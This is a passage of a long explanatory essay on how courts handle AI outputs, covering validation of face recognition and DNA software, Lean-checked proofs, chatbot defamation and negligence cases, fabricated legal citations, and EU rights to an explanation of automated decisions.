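State courts hear most American criminal cases, and each state has its own rules of evidence. Even if Rule 707 were finalized, its standard would apply to a typical police face match only if the state adopted a similar rule. According to Bellin's abstract, the states have been unable to agree on a solution.

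Individual judges have filled some of the gap. The New York judge in *Weber* and the Washington judge in *Puloka* looked for general acceptance in the field. This test is easier to apply than Rule 702's because it mainly requires finding out what specialists think. But it may exclude a new tool that works well, or admit a popular one that nobody has tested properly on the kind of case at hand. California's law on AI-assisted police reports sets no standard for the program's reliability.

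Ontario, in Canada, has gone further with formal rules than the US federal courts. Wilbur (2026), in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*, reported that the province's Civil Rules Committee had drafted rules on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes, and expected to have the text ready in November. The rules are for civil cases, so they won't help someone arrested because of a face match.

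## Can testing replace a witness who understands the system?

The federal draft rule on AI evidence would, in exceptional cases, accept good test results in place of an expert who can explain the system. People already do this in medicine. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, but nobody knew how it relieved pain until the pharmacologist John Vane discovered the main mechanism in 1971. Doctors were right to prescribe it in the meantime because they could see that it worked. Similarly, most people couldn't explain how a thermometer works, but they can check that it reads about 0 degrees Celsius in melting ice and 100 in boiling water.

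An explanation can even be worse evidence than a test. In the 1980s, many doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because such heartbeats often came before sudden death. When researchers compared two of these drugs with a placebo, more of the patients taking the drugs died. Before that study, a cardiologist questioned in court could have given an honest, well-informed answer that was wrong. Similarly, a programmer may be able to explain every line of a DNA program without knowing how often it errs.

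Meltzer (2024), a judge, takes the opposite view in *Why Black Box AI Evidence Should Not Be Allowed in Criminal Cases*, arguing that a defendant can't challenge a mistaken output if nobody can trace how the system produced it. For example, the image classifier ResNet-50 labelled a dragonfly on a woven mat a manhole cover, with 99 percent confidence, and retracing that answer would mean following about 10 billion operations. But the picture comes from a collection of photographs that classifiers get wrong, so it doesn't show how common such errors are. The 99 percent was also the program's own score, which a validation study would replace with a measured success rate.

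Meltzer's stronger point is that most errors in court are harder to see than a dragonfly mislabeled as a manhole cover, which anyone can recognize as wrong. A doctor can often see whether a drug is helping a patient, and stop it if it isn't. But a court that convicts someone on a face match may never learn whether the match was right, so the testing has to be good enough beforehand.

### How much a clean record proves

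Suppose a laboratory tests a program on 300 samples with known answers, and the program gets every one right. Its error rate might still not be zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of n correct answers in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians commonly set that chance at 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For large n, the solution is very close to p = 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This value of p is the 95 percent upper bound on the error rate. After 300 error-free trials, the bound is 1 percent, so the program could still be wrong as often as once in every hundred cases. Lowering the bound to 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 error-free trials.

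The formula works only if the trials are independent and resemble the case in court. A laboratory that compares each of 100 DNA mixtures with a million profiles makes 100 million comparisons, but it has tested only 100 mixtures. If only 15 of the 300 samples were as faint as the one in the case, the clean record is much weaker evidence about faint samples, because 15 correct answers cannot rule out an error rate of about 18 percent.

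### A hundred false matches and one true one

Even a very low error rate can mislead in a large search, as the officer's face match showed. If a program wrongly matches two different people once in 100,000 comparisons, a search of 10 million faces should produce about 100 false matches and at most one correct match. Even if the program never misses anyone, a match chosen at random has less than a 1 percent chance of being correct.

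The odds formula for DNA evidence gives the same answer. The match is about 100,000 times more probable if the photograph shows the right man than if it shows someone else, so the likelihood ratio is about 100,000. With prior odds of 1 to 10 million, the posterior odds are 1 to 100. But if other evidence had narrowed the suspects to about 1,000 people, the same match would make the odds about 100 to 1 that he is the right man. A validation study can supply the likelihood ratio, but a court also needs to know how investigators came to compare this person's face.

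### What current face recognition figures measure

The best programs now do much better than 1 in 100,000. NIST, the US measurement agency, continually tests developers' programs on photographs that the developers don't have. In the March 2025 results, the Japanese company NEC had the lowest error rate for searches of 12 million mugshots, 0.07 percent, according to Biometric Update's *NEC and Keyless identify high marks in NIST face biometrics benchmark*.

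That figure counts missed matches, not false ones. In the talk *Challenges and Opportunities in Face Recognition*, Klare (2025), a developer at the company ROC, notes that NIST measures misses in these searches with the false positive rate fixed at 0.3 percent. At that setting, about 3 in 1,000 searches for someone who isn't in the database will return a candidate. With 12 million photographs in the database, that is roughly one false match in 4 billion comparisons.

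Suppose police run 1,000 searches at these rates. If 500 of the people are in the database, the program will find nearly all of them and return one or two false matches. If only ten are in it, the program will find those ten and return about three false matches, so almost a quarter of the matches will be wrong, even though the program is just as accurate as in the first case.

Police often use such programs to find leads instead. In NIST's investigation setting there is no minimum score, so every search returns a candidate. Biometric Update reported that a program from the company Keyless ranked the right person first in 99.93 percent of these searches, in a database of 1.6 million mugshots. But that percentage covers only searches for people who were in the database, and a search for anyone else returns only wrong candidates.

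More recent results show how little people can learn from a ranking. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August that it had come first in most of NIST's search scenarios and had cut its errors on border photographs by more than 40 percent since its 2025 entry. The announcement included no error rates, so nobody could use it to work out how likely a match is to be right.

*Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a presentation by a NIST scientist, lists the conditions under which a face search should always succeed. Police need a recent, leading program, a database photograph that isn't too old, and an unmanipulated image with few quality problems. An image outside these limits can make the search miss the right person, and a very small one, such as 32 by 24 pixels, can also give two different people a high similarity score.

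The error rate also depends on who is in the photographs. Grother describes one program for comparing pairs of photographs, set to allow about 3 false matches in 100,000 comparisons. Among men aged 20 to 35, it falsely matched about 1 in 24,000 pairs from Eastern Europe and 1 in 1,550 pairs from West Africa. An average that included both groups would understate the risk of a false match for a West African defendant.

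British police found a larger difference in a program they had been using for years. They use it to search about 19 million custody photographs roughly 25,000 times a month. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of an independent test by the National Physical Laboratory states that, at the police's usual setting, the program returned the right person in over 99 percent of searches when that person was in the database. DIGIT reported false positive rates of 0.04 percent for white people, 4.0 percent for Asian people and 5.5 percent for Black people. At those rates, 10,000 searches for people who aren't in the database would produce false leads in about 4 searches if those people were all white and 550 if they were all Black.

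Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police had pushed to use the biased system after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. The error rate therefore depended partly on how many wrong names the police were willing to accept. A second Home Office *Summary* (2025) reported that IDEMIA's replacement can search accurately at settings with no significant difference between groups. A court would still need to know which setting the police had used.

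### Valid in general and valid in this case

These figures raise two questions, which *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), a report to President Obama by the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), calls foundational validity and validity as applied. A method has foundational validity if studies show that it works and how often it errs, and validity as applied if someone used it properly in the case at hand. A breath analyzer can have foundational validity, for instance, but a reading is worthless if someone skipped the calibration.

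With a learned model, following the procedure may mean little more than uploading a file. It is harder to tell whether that file resembles the ones in the study. London's Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police already knew from NIST's results that their face recognition program performed well. According to *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology*, they still had the National Physical Laboratory test it in the settings where officers would use it.

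PCAST also wanted jurors to hear both the best estimate of an error rate and its upper bound. In one large study, fingerprint examiners wrongly matched prints from different people six times in 3,628 comparisons. The best estimate from that study is 1 in 604, and the upper bound is 1 in 306.

Prosecutors complained that the council's report ignored vast amounts of research and usurped the role of the courts. The blog for-sci-law (2016) replied that assessing the science was not the same as deciding cases, and that anyone was free to disagree with the assessment. The Justice Department declined to adopt the recommendations on admissibility. PCAST (2017) answered its critics in an addendum. At a forensic science conference, AAFS (2018), one speaker said that the report itself had "an unacceptable error rate", but also that laboratories were carrying out more of the error-rate studies that PCAST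 wanted.

PCAST created part of the difficulty itself. According to for-sci-law's *PCAST on foundational validity* (2016), the council meant its two terms to correspond to Rule 702's requirements that methods be reliable and be reliably applied. If so, a judge could not admit evidence that lacked foundational validity. Yet the council also said it was leaving admissibility to judges.

PCAST found adequate support for programs like STRmix only for mixtures of up to three people in which the smallest contributor supplied at least 20 percent of the DNA. In the Michigan case in which Amber Smith testified about STRmix, the contributor whom prosecutors identified as Daniel Gissantaner had supplied about 7 percent. The trial judge excluded the result, but the appeals court allowed it. Courts have been more willing to adopt PCAST's distinction, which was already in Rule 702, than its view of how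 much testing is enough.

### Who ran the test, and on what?

A company that tests its own product can choose which results to publish. If a program is wrong 1 percent of the time, it has about a 5 percent chance of getting through 300 test cases without an error. A company that ran twenty such tests could expect one perfect score and could advertise only that one. Medicine deals with this problem by having researchers publicly register a clinical trial at the start, so others can notice if the results never appear. US forensic software seems to have no comparable requirement.

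Outside testers need access to the software. Some companies' licences forbid customers to publish performance tests, and the maker of TrueAllele refused Berkeley researchers a research licence. NIST's face recognition tests show that access doesn't have to threaten trade secrets. Developers give NIST a program that it can run without seeing how it works, and NIST keeps its test photographs private so that nobody can train a program on them.

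A test result also applies only to the version tested. Grother compared two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Face recognition programs from 2024 and 2025 matched them easily, but two from 2014 failed, including one by NEC, the company with the best mugshot result in March 2025. If a police force runs an old version, its supplier's latest score doesn't measure the accuracy of the program it uses. Updates can also make a program worse on some cases even if they improve it on average. Companies can change an online chatbot without telling its users, so an expert may be unable to test the version that gave a particular answer.

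The labels used to score a test are sometimes wrong. Grother attributes some apparent false matches among the 12 million mugshots to one person appearing under two identities. Klare asks whether the human labels might be wrong when all the best programs give the same "wrong" answer. As programs improve, labelling mistakes matter more because they make up a larger share of the remaining errors.

The results of a good test can also go undisclosed. The Home Office commissioned the test of the police database in late 2023. Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, met regularly with the department but learned of the bias only about a week before publishing its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). A defendant is less likely than a regulator to hear about such a result.

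Testing can replace a witness who understands the system, but only if another witness can answer questions about the test. That witness would have to explain who chose the test cases, how many tests were run, which version of the system was tested, and how closely the test cases resemble the one before the court. Unlike a developer asked why a neural network gave a particular answer, the person who ran the test can know all of these things, so cross-examination works well.

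### Answers that come with a proof

According to Furman, some commenters on the draft federal rule thought that future AI might be "self-validating". This is already nearly true of outputs that come with an easy way to check them. Suppose someone claims that 8,051 is not a prime number. If they add that it equals 83 × 97, anyone can check by multiplying, and it doesn't matter how they found the answer or whether they are honest.

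The program Lean makes this kind of check possible for long mathematical proofs. A person or an AI writes the proof as code, in enough detail for the computer to check every step. Freer and Subramanian's *Lean* (2026) explains that a small, trusted core called the kernel does the checking, so nobody has to trust the author. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes this as a remedy for a "trust bottleneck" in mathematics, because no researcher can personally check every result.

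A proof can cover infinitely many cases, which no number of successful tests can do. *Lean* (de Moura, 2026), a talk by Lean's creator, describes how a general-purpose AI rewrote a compression library in Lean and then proved the code correct for every possible input.

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an internal model. It withdrew three of them within a day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error broke an argument in one paper, and the other two depended on that paper. None of the three came with Lean code. Lean would not have accepted a proof containing that mistake, but it doesn't check whether the theorem in the code matches the one in the paper.

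Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about using Lean, illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ if n is 3 or more. The post gives a line of code that seems to say this but accidentally allows zero, which makes the statement false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake would come to light because Lean would reject any proof. A mistake that makes the statement trivially true is more dangerous. If someone typed that n must be at least 3 and also at most 2, no number would qualify, and Lean would accept a very short proof.

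Someone therefore has to read the statement, which may be much easier than reading the proof. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 13 million lines long, but the theorem's statement takes only a few. But a reader of a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups would need to check about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most difficult ones.

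Readers also need to compare the code with the paper's claims. About 290 of OpenAI's October results came with Lean code, but in about 38 of them the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claimed to prove a conjecture from 1960, but its code covered only a corollary. In December 2026, OpenAI released six papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a problem about the geometry of spheres. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) points out that the Lean proof covers one counterexample, which is enough to disprove the conjecture, but the papers also state that infinitely many exist.

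The checker can have faults too. In 2026, Lean's developers fixed a bug that could have let its kernel accept an invalid proof. De Moura notes that users can export a proof and check it with separate software, so a single bug is much less likely to go unnoticed. Someone also has to run the check. When Anthropic asked the Xena post's author to look at its Fermat proof, the author's computer ran out of memory. The author declined to vouch for the proof until Anthropic provided a machine powerful enough to check it.

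### What a proof can't settle

Proving that a program is correct works when the right answer follows entirely from rules and inputs that people can write down. Much of the software used in court has a part that fits this description. For example, a proof could show that a DNA program correctly calculates the formula its designers published, which would rule out a hidden rule like the one that dropped a locus in New York's program. It could not show that the formula describes real DNA well or that the laboratory chose a sensible threshold.

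Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, would have been a good candidate for proof, since its developers could in principle have proved that it never recorded one transfer several times. But they would first have had to write down what the program should do if the screen froze and the user pressed Enter again. People who overlook a problem when they write the software may also overlook it when they write the requirements.

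No proof can establish that two photographs show the same man, because his identity doesn't follow from the pixels. The same is true of a prediction that someone will reoffend, or a statement in a police report that a driver refused to get out of the car. For these outputs, courts have to rely on testing and independent evidence about the case.

Many chatbot answers contain both kinds of claim. In *Weber*, the New York trust case, a spreadsheet could have checked Copilot's arithmetic but not the fund's returns. A lawyer can look up a case that a chatbot cites and check whether it supports the argument. A party who wants to use such an answer in court would usually do better to offer the spreadsheet, the records or the case instead.

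## Who is liable for a false statement that no person made?

Most false AI outputs mislead a customer, an employer or a journalist and are never offered as evidence in court. A court considers them only when someone seeks compensation, and the judge must then decide who is liable for a statement that no person wrote.

The question of liability was fairly easy to answer in an early Canadian case. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot answered that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to the airline's real policy, which ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt flew from Vancouver to Toronto and back, applied within the 90 days and got nothing, although an employee admitted that the chatbot had used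 "misleading words".

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued before the Civil Resolution Tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot, and saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the site against another.

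Moffatt won on negligent misrepresentation, which requires a duty of care, a misleading statement made without reasonable care, and a loss to someone who reasonably relied on it. It doesn't require anyone at Air Canada to have known about the chatbot's answer. Air Canada told Rivers nothing about how the chatbot worked, but he still found that the airline had been careless. In practice, the airline had to justify its chatbot, and it lost partly because it made little effort to do so.

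Rivers awarded C$650.88 in damages, and interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02. The damages should have come to C$670.88 by the decision's figures. Rivers made two C$10 arithmetic errors, both to Moffatt's disadvantage, which anyone can find because he showed his working.

### What somebody has to know

Air Canada misinformed its own customer about its own fares. The problem is harder when a chatbot's answer damages the reputation of someone who never used it. Defamation is a false statement, communicated to a third person, that harms someone's reputation. In the US, the injured person generally also has to prove fault. A public figure must prove "actual malice", which means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. A private person usually has to prove at least negligence.

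These rules suit a newspaper, where a reporter wrote the sentence, an editor read it, and a lawyer can ask both what they knew. When a chatbot answers a user's question, nobody at the company has read the answer. The company's engineers know that the model will produce false statements about some people, but not which statements or which people.

AI companies can't easily rely on Section 230, the US law that protects websites from liability for what other people post. *Can AI Libel You?*, by the law professors Volokh and Bambauer, explains why the law doesn't cover content that a company's own AI generates.

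### The radio host and the journalist

In May 2023 the journalist Fred Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a legal complaint for an article. The summary falsely described the complaint as a suit against Mark Walters, a radio host, for fraud and embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia. In May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason ruled for the company without a trial, on several separate grounds.

The first reason was that the output had no defamatory meaning. Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025) describes the test as what a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could have concluded. According to Mealey's *OpenAI Escapes Radio Host's Claim That ChatGPT Defamed Him* (2025), the judge thought no reasonable reader would have taken the output as fact, given the record and the program's warnings. Riehl himself had not believed it either.

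Cason also found no fault. Walters argued that OpenAI had been reckless because it marketed ChatGPT as a research tool while knowing that it invented things. Cason required evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known this particular output would probably be false, and there was none. Gibson Dunn, which represented OpenAI, adds that Walters could not prove even negligence or recover any damages.

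Any one of these grounds could have defeated the claim, so the ruling is a weak guide to cases where only one applies. Riehl's reading of the false summary was also unusually harmless, because he had access to the complaint itself and never published the summary.

### Customers who believed it

Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota with about 200 employees, has a stronger case on both points. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* gives the company's account. In late 2024, Wolf River's sales staff noticed that customers were cancelling contracts. Former customers said they had read in Google search results that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices, but no government had ever sued it.

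If these allegations are true, the readers believed the output, acted on it and cost the company money. Wolf River may also need to prove only negligence if the court doesn't regard it as a public figure. The case has moved slowly, partly because the parties disputed which court should hear it. A federal judge sent it back to Minnesota's state courts after Google missed a deadline, according to Reason's *Large Libel Models*, a running list of such cases.

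### When the company has been told

Robby Starbuck, a filmmaker and conservative activist, sued over an AI chatbot's false claim that he took part in the January 6, 2021 riot at the US Capitol. Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* (2026) reports that the parties settled within four months. In October 2025 he sued Google over 22 outputs, including invented accusations of sexual assault and an invented criminal record. He tried to prove that people at the company knew about the false outputs, which Walters had been unable to prove in his own case. Google has not argued that any of the outputs is true.

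In July 2026, Judge Adams of the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC*. She explained that when the defendant is an organisation, the guilty state of mind has to be "brought home" to the people responsible for the publication. Starbuck alleges that he complained publicly in December 2023 and February 2024, and that a Google employee tried to help him, failed, and resigned. His side also wrote to Google's legal department on July 31 and August 12, 2025, before any of the 22 outputs at issue.

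Google objected that its lawyers were not the people who control the model. Adams would not assume this, because managing such a tool is "certainly a team effort". The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) had pointed out when Starbuck filed the suit that the relevant knowledge is the company's, not the AI's. A clear warning can therefore supply the missing mental state. But Adams had not seen what either letter said. The first disputed outputs also date from August 14, two days after the second letter, so a jury might think Google needed more time to fix the problem.

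Starbuck's other theory is much weaker. He alleges that Google's AI admitted to a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike, and to giving 2,843,917 users false statements about him. In *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, Calvert (2026) discusses the first alleged admission as a "sensational" way to prove actual malice, echoing the judge's word. Judge Adams let both allegations stand because Delaware law requires only that a claim could possibly succeed, and she would not rule out, before any evidence, that the AI could understand its own programming.

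That may be procedurally right, but neither admission should carry much weight at trial. A chatbot can invent facts about itself just as it can about Starbuck. Google's records are a far better source for how many people saw the outputs.

A second suit against Google passed the same stage in September, this time in a federal court, where a claim must be plausible, not just possible. The plaintiff, James Keene, says he is a former FBI operative, and Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026) identifies him as the protagonist of the television series *Black Bird*. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results, had described him as serving a life sentence for murdering three women. The court treats him as a public figure for this purpose, so he also has to prove actual malice.

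Keene's amended complaint shows how hard it can be to define what a warning covers. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) summarises his allegations that he complained in May 2025 and that Google apologised privately for what it called an unknown error by its AI. He alleges that in June 2026 an Overview still described him as serving life without parole, and that in September another called him a "former drug-dealing kingpin", which he says is also false. The life sentence is plainly the error he reported. The kingpin claim is new, so a court has to decide whether a company that knows its system invents crimes about a man also knows that the next one is probably invented.

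### The Munich ruling

German courts have mostly avoided the question of who knew. In September 2025 a court in Hamburg ordered xAI to stop its chatbot Grok from repeating a false claim about the funding of Campact, a campaign group. On May 28, 2026 a regional court in Munich issued a much fuller judgment against Google (LG München I, 2026).

A publishing house and its subsidiary sued over AI Overviews that appeared in searches for the publisher's name with the German word for "scam", which Google's search box had suggested. One overview began by answering yes, the publisher was known for dubious business practices. It then described subscription traps and frequent name changes, and advised readers what to do. The first source it cited was a law firm's warning that concerned a different business and didn't mention either plaintiff.

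Vetrugno (2026) explains that German law distinguishes direct from indirect responsibility for an unlawful statement. Courts have long treated ordinary search engines as only indirectly responsible, so the search engines have to act once someone reports an obvious violation. Google wanted the same treatment for its AI Overviews. The Munich judges refused and treated the statement as Google's own, because the Overview had its own wording and structure, made claims that appeared in none of the linked pages, and was produced by algorithms that only Google could influence.

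The judges also noticed that the lighter rule would leave the publishers with nobody to sue. The owners of the linked websites had never made the false claims, and Google would not have to act unless the falsehood was obvious at first sight. This is the strongest part of the judgment, because search engines were given a lighter duty on the grounds that somebody else had written the page, and nobody had written these claims.

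The judges considered whether Google's duty to check should begin only once someone complains, but didn't have to decide, because the publishers had complained. Google had answered their first message by saying it couldn't process complaints at that address, and a search eight days later still produced a similar Overview. By the time of the judgment, the Overviews had changed, and one included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious firm, so Google could evidently correct this kind of error.

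The court could ignore Google's state of mind because the publishers wanted an injunction, an order to stop, which doesn't require fault under German law. Google faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach of the order. To win damages for past harm, a business like Wolf River would generally still have to prove intent or negligence. Connor reported for Deutsche Welle that the judgment was not final and that Google planned to appeal.

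### Ways to fill the gap

Liability after notice is the smallest change to existing law. It gives a company a clear duty and doesn't require anyone to predict which false sentence a model will produce. But it does nothing about harm done before the first complaint. Wolf River's customers had cancelled before Wolf River knew what they had read. Someone falsely described in a private chat may never learn of it.

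Negligence in design looks at what the developer did before anyone complained. A common way to judge whether a precaution was reasonable is a formula from a 1947 American case about a barge. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent and L is the size of that harm. Suppose a company could check every accusation in its summaries against the linked pages for $2 million a year. If this would prevent 40 false accusations a year that each do $100,000 of damage, the expected harm is $4 million and the company should make the check. If it would prevent only ten, the harm is $1 million. The company may then leave the check out, and the ten people it defames get nothing.

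The Munich judges described a precaution much like this one when they wrote that Google could compare an Overview with its source pages. In most cases, though, a plaintiff would need the company's internal test results to estimate any of these numbers. Walters lost on negligence partly because he had little evidence of what a careful developer would have done differently.

Strict product liability would make the company pay for harm from a defective product however careful it had been. The ten people in the example could then recover damages if a court accepted that a false accusation is a defect. The company would still have a reason to make the check when it is worth the money, and to drop a feature if the harm exceeds what the feature earns.

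This approach has legal problems in both the US and the EU. The US Supreme Court held in *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974) that states can't impose liability for defamation without fault, at least on matters of public concern. American courts have also been reluctant to treat words as products. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected a product liability claim by two people who had needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia. The EU's new product liability directive covers software, but it compensates for injury, damaged property and lost data, not for a damaged reputation.

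The Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024) that AI programs have no intentions, so any rule that depends on intention would give the companies behind them an advantage that no human speaker has. They propose holding those companies to objective standards instead, as the law already does when someone uses an agent to act for them. A court would ask whether the people who designed and deployed the system had taken reasonable steps to reduce the risk of defamation, rather than what anyone believed about a particular sentence.

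For a private plaintiff, a test of reasonable design comes close to ordinary negligence, and *Moffatt* shows that a tribunal can apply such a standard without much difficulty. For a public figure, the test would be a large change, because actual malice depends on what the defendant actually knew or suspected. That rule is constitutional, so neither a state court nor a legislature can replace it. Starbuck and Keene therefore have to prove knowledge or suspicion, whatever scholars think of the requirement, unless the Supreme Court decides that the rule doesn't fit AI.

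### Free speech and disclaimers

The Supreme Court adopted the actual malice rule because it feared that people who could be sued for honest mistakes would also keep quiet about things that were true. A program can't be intimidated this way, which is a good reason to doubt that it needs the same protection, but the company that runs it can be. The easiest way for the company to avoid liability is to make its chatbot refuse questions about living people. A voter who asks about a candidate's criminal record would then get no answer, even if the candidate has one.

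The strength of this objection depends on the rule. Strict liability for every false sentence would encourage blanket refusals. A duty to check accusations against the pages they cite would encourage fewer of them, because an accurate report would pass the check. The developers' speech also needs less protection than a newspaper's in one respect. Nobody at Google was trying to express the view that a Munich publisher ran subscription traps, and a company that disowns a statement can't easily claim it as its own opinion.

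Companies also rely on disclaimers, which helped OpenAI in Georgia. Courts in the newer American cases have not yet tested this defence on full evidence. Adams declined to consider a disclaimer that wasn't in the record, and the judge in Keene's case treated it as a disputed fact whether a disclaimer had appeared.

A disclaimer is honest, and it is useful to someone who can easily check the answer, as Riehl could. It is less useful to other readers because the same warning accompanies every answer and doesn't show which ones to doubt. It may not protect the person the answer describes either. Suppose an employer reads that one of two equally good applicants has a conviction for assault, and thinks there is only a 30 percent chance that this is true. The employer will probably still hire the other one. Eugene Volokh writes, in a post that Reason lists, that a statement can be defamatory even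 if readers know there is a considerable risk that it is wrong.

The Munich judges added that a publisher normally remains liable for a false statement even if readers could have disproved it with more research. German courts already apply this rule when people read only the headlines on a front page. The judges also doubted that Google wanted its argument to succeed, because an Overview would save little time if readers had to check it against every link.

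### A signature

An older legal way of dealing with text of uncertain origin is to make somebody sign it. Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer, or a party without one, to sign every court filing. The signer certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry and that the legal arguments have a proper basis. If a filing cites a case that a chatbot invented, the court can hold the signer responsible without knowing how the chatbot came up with it.

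The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a passenger's injury suit against an airline. Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT to research the passenger's brief, and his colleague Peter LoDuca signed it because Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court. Six of the decisions the brief cited did not exist. When the airline's lawyers couldn't find them, the judge ordered LoDuca to file copies. Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, believed its answer that it was, and gave LoDuca texts that ChatGPT had also made up.

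Judge Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He said that using a reliable AI tool was not improper, but held that lawyers must make sure their filings are accurate. He especially criticized these two for standing by the cases after the court questioned them. LoDuca had worked with Schwartz for decades and trusted him, so he signed without reading any of the decisions, certifying a check that neither of them had made.

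AI-invented material continued to appear in court filings despite the publicity. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher who keeps a public database of rulings on such material, had recorded more than 500 by November 2025, and the total has grown since. Many of the rulings involve people without lawyers, but some involve large firms. In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), a lawyer at one firm used AI to prepare an outline and sent it to another firm, whose lawyers put its citations into a brief without checking them. The retired judge who imposed the penalty of about $31,000 wrote that the false citations had nearly persuaded him.

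Courts have responded with heavier penalties. In July 2025 Judge Anna Manasco removed three lawyers from an Alabama prison case, *Johnson v. Dunn*, after one of them added false citations from ChatGPT to filings and the others failed to catch them. She wrote that if fines and embarrassment worked, "there would not be so many cases to cite". Two federal judges acknowledged similar failures in their own chambers later that year. They had to withdraw faulty orders issued after their staff used AI.

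These numbers don't show that signatures are useless. American courts receive millions of filings a year, and nobody knows how many lawyers found an invented case and removed it because their name was on the brief. AI use has also grown so fast that the count could rise even if each user had become more careful. But the database includes only errors that somebody noticed. In a California appeal decided in September 2025, 21 of the 23 case quotations in the opening brief were fabricated. The court discovered this itself, fined the lawyer $10,000, and refused to award the other side its legal fees, partly because the opposing lawyers had not noticed the fabrications.

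The record shows that a signature is much better at settling who is to blame than at making that person check. This is discouraging because lawyers work under conditions that strongly favour checking. They can look up a cited case in a few minutes, the opposing lawyer has every reason to look it up too, and the signer's career may depend on it. Checking is much harder for police officers who sign AI-drafted reports and for analysts who sign for a DNA program's result.

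Some judges have therefore asked for a second signature, certifying that a person has checked any text written with AI. A federal appeals court in New Orleans proposed a similar rule but dropped it in 2024, after lawyers objected that they already had this duty. Courts would probably accomplish more by requiring every citation to link to the decision in an official database, so that a clerk or a simple program could test the links before a judge read the brief. Requiring copies would not be enough, since LoDuca filed copies of invented decisions. Testing links would catch only invented cases, and someone would still have to read the real ones to see whether they support the argument.

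## What explanation can an affected person demand?

Someone who has lost a loan or a job because of a machine's output usually needs to know what went wrong before they can decide whether to sue. People in the EU have a general right to an explanation of certain automated decisions. The US has no general federal equivalent, so what a person can learn depends on who made the decision and what it was about.

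### The rights in EU data protection law

The main EU rights are in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that a machine makes alone, if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. When an organisation relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person ask for a human to step in, give their point of view and contest the decision. Under Article 15, the person can also get a copy of their data and "meaningful information about the logic involved".

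This left a possible gap when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. The first company could say that it had decided nothing, and the second that it didn't know how the score worked. The EU's Court of Justice addressed this in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. According to Arthur Cox's *how much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, keep or end a contract with someone.

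### A phone contract for €10 a month

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman known as CK because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her not creditworthy in an automated assessment. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, describes her long attempt to find out why.

The agency gave CK a score and told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". This information suggested that her credit was very good, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal. In October 2019 an Austrian court ruled that the agency had not told her enough. The City Council of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the agency had already met its obligations, although the agency had told her nothing more. She went back to court.

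That court appointed an expert, who thought CK needed the data about her, the mathematical formula, the value the agency had assigned her for each factor, and the ranges within which different people got the same value. To let her check all this, the agency would also have to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation". A company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a form the person can understand, and can't refuse because its system is complicated. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The Court suggested that a company might satisfy the rule by telling the person how far a change in their data would have changed the result.

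This is a sensible rule for someone who wants to understand a decision. It is less helpful to CK, who had reason to think that the agency's explanation was untrue, because a short explanation is easier to follow than a formula but harder to check. The Court did allow her to demand the credit profile that the phone company had received, and the agency would have to explain why that profile differed from what it had told her.

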